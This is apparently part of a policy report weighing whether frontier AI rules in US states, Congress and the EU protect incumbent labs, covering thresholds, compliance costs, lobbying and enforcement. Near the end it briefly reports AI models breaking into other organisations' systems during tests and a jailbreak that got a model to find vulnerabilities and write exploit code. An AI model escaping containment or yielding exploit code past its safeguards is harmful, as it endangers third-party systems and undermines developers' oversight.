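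Altman would have exempted companies below a threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the binding duties in the 2026 House draft would apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Jayapal's plan would require companies of every size to get permission, though size would determine who grants it. The three people in a garage are a fair test of this plan, though not of the others, because they would need a safety officer and three outside directors, more people than the company has.

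The billion-dollar threshold would matter more for companies training frontier models. Investors who fund a frontier training run will usually value the company at more than $1 billion before it has released anything. Such an entrant would need individual approval from Congress, which has not passed even one general law on frontier models. A start-up worth $900 million might have good reason to refuse new investment that would push it over the threshold.

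The leading companies would also need charters and would face the same vote. Much of the charter's effect would depend on the transition. If existing companies could operate while Congress considered their applications, the charter would work like the barber's licence, letting established firms keep working while newcomers waited. If existing companies had to stop, the charter would hurt the leaders first. Requiring approval for each high-risk system would slow leaders and entrants alike, as reactor licensing did.

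#### Separating models from data centres

Another part of the framework would limit concentration directly by barring companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI systems. Chartered companies would also have to stay out of search, social media, retail and banking.

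Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that limiting access to the market in this way would end the large companies' dominance of AI and allow "alternative responsible AI models to emerge". Separation could help an independent developer, which would rent computers from a cloud company with no model of its own to favour and would no longer compete with a model built into the search engine most people use.

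But the same rules would remove some of the strongest challengers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta could not keep both its social networks and a chartered AI business, and Amazon could not develop models while running shops and data centres. The framework would also ban cross-equity stakes. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic helped pay for the training that put both labs at the frontier, and the next start-up could not raise money this way.

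Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework, according to Broadband Breakfast. She compared AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plant operators, which must all accept government conditions before they can open. Those industries are a reasonable precedent for public control, but the histories of drug approval and reactor licensing are discouraging for new companies trying to enter the market.

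On the day Jayapal released her plan, Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026) argued that federal oversight would favour the largest firms because they have the money, lawyers and staff to deal with it. The column was about another Democrat, Ro Khanna, but its argument applies better to a charter with no small-company exemption than to most AI bills. It doesn't apply to the separation rules, which would force some of the largest firms to give up whole businesses.

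Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". If the term covers anyone who sells a product built on another company's model, thousands of small software firms would need charters even though they don't train models. If it covers only companies that train large models, most of the burden on small firms would disappear, but a well-funded entrant would still have to persuade Congress.

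## State laws that apply only to large developers

Jayapal's charter would apply to AI companies of every size, but the state laws on frontier AI put most of their duties on a few large developers. California, New York and Illinois have each adopted one since September 2025, and all three laws derive from a stricter California bill that never became law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises these as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers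 would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. A developer whose violation caused harm could have been liable for up to 10 percent of its spending on computing to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. One of his reasons was that its threshold, which protected small companies, limited it to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

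Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill became law a year to the day after the veto and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and any companies under common control together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

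A frontier developer below the revenue line must publish a few facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish safety staff who report certain dangers. A large frontier developer must do all this and also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. It must follow that framework, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model, and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

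New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December covered models with computing costs above $100 million. It also covered models costing over $5 million that were trained on the output of a larger one, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' alerts. Hochul thought the text was too vague and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

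Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, largely copies the other two laws. Its main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is a requirement that large frontier developers get an independent audit every year. The Illinois fine in the table comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, a news aggregator's summary of the bill before Pritzker signed it.

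| Bill | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocols before training, shutdown ability, yearly audit | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for a repeat | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
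| RAISE Act, New York | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Similar to RAISE, plus a yearly independent audit | $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |

Two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who would check developers, and neither has a size threshold. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage, and those that didn't volunteer would not be fined. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* sets out a similar exchange, in which several private bodies compete to oversee developers. The 2025 version of AB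 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state from January 1, 2027, and would restrict them from taking jobs with companies they had just audited.

A voluntary certificate can still favour large companies. If the leading labs have legal protection and a newcomer doesn't, a cautious customer may choose a leading lab. The newcomer could buy a certificate too, but the price would take a larger share of its budget. Under AB 1405, a public register would make it easier for a newcomer to find an auditor, but strict rules on auditors might leave few to choose from and push up their fees.

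### Who supported each bill

The positions in the table come from public letters and statements, the list of supporters and opponents in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and, for Illinois, Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

| Bill | In favour | Against, or wanting changes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, the founder of xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta; the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; many start-up founders |
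| SB 53 | Anthropic; small AI companies such as Elicit and Scorecard | Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, by the time Hochul signed | Andreessen Horowitz; trade groups whose members include Google and Meta; Anthropic had criticised an earlier text |
| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Trade groups, partly over the effect on open-source work |

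SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with the claim of regulatory capture. It was the strictest of these bills, and three of the leading companies fought it. OpenAI argued that a state law would slow progress and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. The investors who fund OpenAI's would-be competitors also opposed the bill. Musk, whose AI company was then little more than a year old, supported it. If the bill had mainly protected incumbents, one would expect roughly the opposite positions.

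The design of the fines may explain some of the opposition. A fine of 10 percent of training costs would be $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing and $100 million for one that took $1 billion, so the companies with the largest models faced the largest fines. SB 53 instead has a flat maximum fine of $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue.

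The leading labs became more supportive as the bills became less demanding. In its letter on SB 53, quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. This fits what the former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected, that companies want the law to require what they already do. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices but left out Meta and xAI, although both had published safety frameworks by then. If SB 53 raises any rival's costs, that rival is more likely to be Meta or xAI than a start-up, and both companies can afford it.

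In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act because it might allow fines of millions of dollars for minor, technical violations, which he considered a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Clark's objection is the opposite of what one would expect from a company trying to burden its competitors, but it required no sacrifice from Anthropic, which would have faced the same fines.

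There is better evidence that companies weakened the bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions Wiener's side made on SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed both whistleblower protection for contractors and public access to assessments of models that companies use internally. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the lighter final text to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. This looks more like corrosive capture than anti-competitive capture, but a legislator can also accept an opponent's amendment because it improves the bill.

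California also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million during these negotiations. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups then complained that SB 53 exempted small developers. They wrote that small companies could build dangerous models, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how capable a small developer's model could be. A critic could read this as a request to spread the burden to smaller rivals. It could also have been an attempt to make the bill harder to pass, since covering more companies creates more opponents. But the governor's experts had made the same point, so the complaint doesn't show which motive the trade groups had.

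Of the three laws, Illinois's best fits the critics' theory, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and it imposes the heaviest duty, a yearly audit. But most of the other companies that the audit requirement covers are as rich as those two.

#### Money on both sides

Most of the large sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules, with more than $100 million in commitments. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. One of its first targets was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees and, by February 2026, planned to spend $65 million on state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

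These figures add up to $190 million against strict state rules and $20 million in favour. They cover politics across the country as well as these bills, and Anthropic is not the only donor on its side. Still, critics who think state safety rules help incumbents have to explain why Meta, and OpenAI's president with his own money, paid to oppose them. They may have wanted a single federal law. Anthropic's spending fits the critics' account more easily, but it is also consistent with the company believing its own warnings.

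### What a size threshold solves

The simple form of the capture claim doesn't hold for the three state laws, because a three-person startup doesn't train models with 10^26 operations. It can also build products on another developer's model without taking on that developer's duties.

The laws also exempt much larger newcomers from some requirements. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would have to publish basic facts about the model on release and report serious incidents. It would not need a framework or an audit until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Until then, California could not fine it under SB 53, because the civil penalties clause covers only large frontier developers. New York also limits civil enforcement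 to large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies above the $500 million revenue threshold in 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon passed it long ago through their other businesses. xAI passed it too, because its revenue counts together with that of the social network X and, since February 2026, the rocket company SpaceX. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are also far above the threshold. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere were still below it, based on their 2025 revenue. The laws apply only to companies that have also trained a large enough model.

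#### Companies or models

Dean Ball, who later worked in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, give the fullest argument for basing regulation on company size. They propose applying the rules to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A high enough threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. It would also let a government with few technical experts focus on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would have to update the rule less often.

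They also explain why the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, but was almost certainly trained with too little computation for SB 1047 to cover it. A model can give better answers by spending more time on a question, which doesn't add to its training computation. It is also unclear which computation to count. A developer may restart a failed run, or use one model to write training data for another. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but doesn't settle those two cases. A company near the threshold could choose a counting method that keeps it below, and regulators might then have to inspect its training records, which would be another burden.

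Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical about company size in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested. They warn against generic measures such as headcount because Anthropic and OpenAI could look small, a small developer could build a risky model, and a huge company from another industry might be covered for experimenting with AI. They would not use training computation alone either, but accept it as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. They think a company should be able to predict before training whether it will cross a threshold, and outsiders should be able to check.

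The two positions are closer than they seem, because spending on AI research measures company size but is specific to AI, so it avoids much of the experts' objection to headcount. The states combined a computing filter with revenue, which is easy to check from company accounts but is a poor measure of AI activity. The choice between revenue and research spending matters a good deal for competition. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year on training and sells nothing would have the full duties under the Ball and Ramakrishnan proposal, but only the light ones under the state laws. A revenue threshold therefore protects entrants better, but it also leaves a potentially dangerous developer with fewer duties for longer.

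### When a challenger crosses the line

A threshold only postpones the burden for an entrant that succeeds. The year after its revenue reaches $500 million, it must meet the full set of duties, just as it is becoming a serious competitor. It may also be a mid-sized firm by then, and Trebbi and Zhang found that mid-sized firms bear the heaviest burden.

How much this matters depends on the costs. Suppose that the framework, the reports and the audit together cost $5 million a year, an invented figure. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. The smaller company spends forty times as large a share of its revenue, but 1 percent will rarely decide whether a company survives. It is also not a good reason to stay below the threshold, since a company that could grow from $400 million to $800 million in a year would give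 up $300 million in sales to avoid a $5 million expense.

Computing thresholds have a different problem. They cover more companies as training gets cheaper, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor raised against licensing. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price falls by 30 percent a year, the same training run will cost about $17 million in five years. SB 1047's second condition, a training cost of $100 million, would have prevented much of this expansion. The current laws impose the expensive duties only on companies above a revenue threshold, so cheaper computing mostly means that more companies have to publish a page of facts.

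Better training methods have the opposite effect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that an ability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within a year, partly because developers find ways to achieve it with fewer operations. A company could then build a model as capable as today's frontier models without reaching 10^26 operations. So the threshold may cover more companies over time while missing some models that would once have been at the frontier. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation.

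Customers and investors may also push exempt companies to meet the same requirements. A bank that uses one checklist for all suppliers may ask a start-up for the kind of safety framework and audit report it receives from Anthropic. An investor who expects a start-up to lose its exemption in two years may want it to prepare now. This is plausible, and small technology vendors lost customers in a similar way under the GDPR. But contracts rarely become public, so the size of any such effect under the AI laws is hard to measure. Investors worried about lawsuits or break-ins might also ask for these documents without any law.

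A start-up can't easily avoid these laws by choosing where to sell. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. The three laws are similar enough that a developer can use much of the same framework for all of them, but some requirements differ, such as the deadlines for reporting an incident.

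### Compliance costs and enforcement

The best-known independent estimate of the cost of complying with one of these laws is rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, prompted several AI models to estimate how many hours it would take to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The highest figure is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

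The estimate is weak evidence because it is an AI model's guess about legal work, and it predates the final text. But it is consistent with the reasoning of Bommasani and colleagues, who expect disclosure to be fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. A lab that has tested models for years is more likely to have that information than one releasing its first model. Even at ten times the highest estimate, the cost would be less than a third of the $20 million in the earlier example of a rule that hurts small firms.

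These low figures make it harder to explain the political spending as a fight over compliance costs. In a few months, Leading the Future raised more than 200 times the highest cost estimate. Its donors more likely fear what states might require later, or having to follow fifty different sets of rules.

The audits in Illinois could cost more than all the paperwork. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls them a significant new obligation. The cost will depend on what an auditor has to examine. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures might take a small team a few weeks, while repeating its safety tests would take experts and a lot of computing. A $2 million audit would cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold 0.4 percent of its revenue.

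SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force before 2027, so there has been little time for enforcement. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation of a violation, alleging that OpenAI had released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under the law, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

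The public will also learn little from incident reports before 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized summary. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, which keeps costs down for every company, including the leaders. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where no one was hurt, would count only if it did more than $1 billion in damage or if the agents deceived their developer in certain dangerous ways.

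#### Could any of these duties delay training?

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have safety protocols and a shutdown system in place before it started to train a covered model. This could have delayed training, probably most for newcomers, because a lab could have reused most of the work for its next model.

None of the three enacted laws requires developers to get permission before training a model. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model. It also sends the state periodic summaries about internal use, which the state doesn't have to answer. Illinois requires an annual audit, but training can continue in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so the details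 of New York's requirements could still change.

A large developer's own framework could delay its training, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A lab that promised to stop training when a model showed a certain dangerous ability would be legally required to stop. But it could revise the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab that expects to be held to such a promise may prefer to write a vaguer one.

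## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The American state laws exempt companies from most of their duties until revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for the most capable models, so a start-up can face its heaviest duties before it has sold anything. In late 2023 the most vocal opponents of those duties were two European challengers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, backed by their governments.

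### Two tiers of duty

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The act divides these models into two tiers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | Any general-purpose model | Model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | More than 10^23 training operations, and able to generate language, images or video | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the Commission |
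| Main duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | All of these, plus risk assessment and reduction, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Free open-source models | Exempt from most of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary | No exemption |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024. The model has 123 billion parameters, so its training would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 13.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the model's training took about twice the threshold.

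A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computation threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for the computation used to train it, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day it crossed the threshold.

The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, calls for simplified, affordable ways for small firms to comply. But the EU counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees, and Mistral had passed that limit by late 2025. A company that adapts another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then it only has to document the changes. This rule helps most AI start-ups, but not the few that train large models from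 scratch.

The maximum fine can be a larger share of revenue for a small developer than for a large one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, or 3 percent of its revenue, while one with revenue of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 percent. Small firms that break other parts of the act face whichever maximum is lower, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, but that rule doesn't cover fines on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small developer would probably pay much less than the maximum.

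Models that were on the market in Europe before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. The extra time favours established companies, but the advantage won't last long because frontier developers replace their models often.

### The campaign by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 set no separate duties for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on all such models, then called "foundation models". Mistral was two months old at the time and had about twenty employees by the end of the year. Assigning two of them to compliance would have taken a tenth of its staff.

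Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wanted the law to regulate products rather than the models underneath them. He compared a model to the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malware written in it. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, also wanted the rules to cover uses rather than the technology. Cédric O, the former French official who lobbied for Mistral, warned that the act could kill the company.

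In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding duties on foundation models, and the negotiations nearly broke down. The three governments proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish a factsheet on each model, with no penalties at first.

The deal negotiators reached on December 8 gave the campaign only part of what it wanted. The duties remained binding, but the heavier ones applied only above 10^25 operations. At the time, that threshold probably covered GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and no model made in Europe. Free open-source models below it were exempt from most of the paperwork, and developers could use a code of practice to show compliance. The campaign was not responsible for all of this, because negotiators had been discussing a separate tier for the largest models before the three governments objected.

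Exempting every foundation model would also have helped the leading American labs. OpenAI had itself lobbied to soften the act, and in February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Several members of the Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had served a large American company. There is no evidence that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, but the case shows that a challenger and a leader can want the same exemption for different reasons.

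The prediction that the act could kill Mistral has not come true. Mistral crossed the 10^25 threshold within a year of the deal and went on raising money. The negotiators had by then weakened the rules Cédric O was warning about, so this doesn't prove he was wrong about the earlier text. Still, Mistral's survival suggests treating a challenger's claim that regulation will ruin it with as much caution as a leading lab's offer to be regulated.

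### Who signed the code of practice

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies that had accepted the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere.

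xAI signed only the safety chapter. It thought that the rules on transparency and copyright would do harm, according to Outlook Business (2025). Meta refused to sign anything. In Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objects that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

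Mistral signed the safety chapter, and xAI accepted it while rejecting the other two chapters. If the safety chapter were mainly a barrier against challengers, one would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to sign it and challengers like these to refuse. Meta did not sign, although it could easily afford to comply. Its open models get no exemption above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Signing doesn't necessarily mean supporting the law. Meta, which didn't sign, must obey the same law and prove its compliance another way. For a year, the Commission would treat companies that signed as acting in good faith if their compliance had gaps. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In July 2025, the month the code came out, Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking the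 EU to pause much of the act for two years. Mistral evidently preferred a delay, and signed because that was the easier way to comply if it didn't get one. The leading labs may have signed for the same reason.

### Two cost figures, and what they measure

People who argue that the act is too expensive for small companies often cite two figures, €400,000 per system and 17 percent of development cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the €400,000 figure to "some AI systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) applies it only to some types of system, and traces the 17 percent to a 2021 publication by Laurer and colleagues.

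Laurer and his colleagues worked at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped to estimate costs for the Commission. Their 17 percent figure is for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. It is based on a compliance cost of about €29,000 for a system that costs about €170,000 to develop, and it assumes the company has none of the required practices in place. A company that already keeps records and tests its software would pay less.

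The €400,000 figure also dates from 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, applied it to a small company with a high-risk system. Most of it is the cost of building a quality-management system from scratch, which CEPS and its partners had estimated at up to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

Neither figure applies to the duties for general-purpose models, because those duties weren't in the 2021 proposal. Applying the two figures to a frontier model also gives very different results. For a training run that costs €100 million, 17 percent would be €17 million, about 42 times the €400,000.

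There are few estimates of compliance costs for general-purpose models. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, put them at roughly 1 percent of development cost for large foundation models. The think tank favoured binding duties, and it made the estimate before the final text and the code existed. On a €100 million training run, that would be €1 million, which a company able to pay for the run could afford.

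Small European companies may have more trouble with the number of EU laws they face than with the AI Act itself. Most of the difficulties that companies described in interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) came from the overlap between the Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services. That overlap could still favour big firms, which have larger legal departments.

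### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can inspect models and block their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. A developer must tell the Commission about a large model but doesn't need a licence to train or sell it.

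The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. The Mondaq article describes two groups of requests. In the first, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their failure to publish summaries of their training data. In the second, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing.

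The safety questions focused on the leading labs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Both companies received further questions in October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that their replies arrived on November 24 and that the Commission had not penalised either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

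The two companies that critics call the main beneficiaries of safety rules are therefore the first to face a formal safety investigation under the act. The requests about training data may burden smaller developers more, but the Commission has not published the list of recipients.

### What has happened to European developers

Aleph Alpha gave up competing at the frontier. In September 2024 Andrulis said that having a European language model was no longer enough for a business, and the company turned to helping governments and firms use AI. The act's duties for general-purpose models started almost a year later. Competition from much richer American labs is a simpler explanation for the company's change than those duties, although investors could have anticipated them.

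Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML provided most of the money. If the heavier duties cost Mistral €5 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, the annual cost would be about 0.3 percent of the €1.7 billion. Mistral released Mistral Large 3 as an open-weight model in December 2025.

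Two companies are too few to show what the act did to European AI. Mistral might have raised more without it, or less, since some of its customers want a supplier comfortable with European law. But Mistral's funding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the act's duties make a European challenger impossible to finance.

### Late releases and continued training

The leading labs have delayed or withheld products in Europe several times, mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American release, because the Irish privacy regulator had questions. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in early 2025, almost three months after its American release. In 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that can interpret images from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and was in a dispute at the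 time over training on Europeans' posts.

All these decisions came before August 2025, so the duties for general-purpose models can't have caused them directly, though Meta may have had the coming rules in mind. The delays didn't stop development. Meta trained its Llama 4 models and released them in April 2025, again under a licence that excluded European companies.

A delay in Europe can slow a developer indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for training. If a company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and releases everything there three months late, it loses at most 5 percent of a year's sales, and less if Europeans keep paying for its older models. Withholding a model can even help a European rival such as Mistral, which then faces one fewer competitor at home. It hurts European start-ups that wanted to build on Meta's model.

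Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's internal use of a model counts as putting it on the European market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Using a withheld model in California to help train its successor would probably not count. The expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could extend the act's reach, because the break-ins happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the act has exemptions for research, but the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during that research. If the Commission wins on that point, the leading labs might have to test more cautiously during development, wherever they sell the finished models.

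## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. The European Commission can also recall an AI model, but under a law that sets out when it may do so, and the Commerce Department had no comparable law. The order seems to count against the claim that government intervention protects the leading labs.

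The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. The main dates come from company statements, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

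| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order sets up voluntary government reviews of frontier models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 18 | Four members of Congress ask Commerce for its evidence and criteria |
| June 26 | Commerce allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners |
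| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

### Why both models disappeared worldwide

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same.

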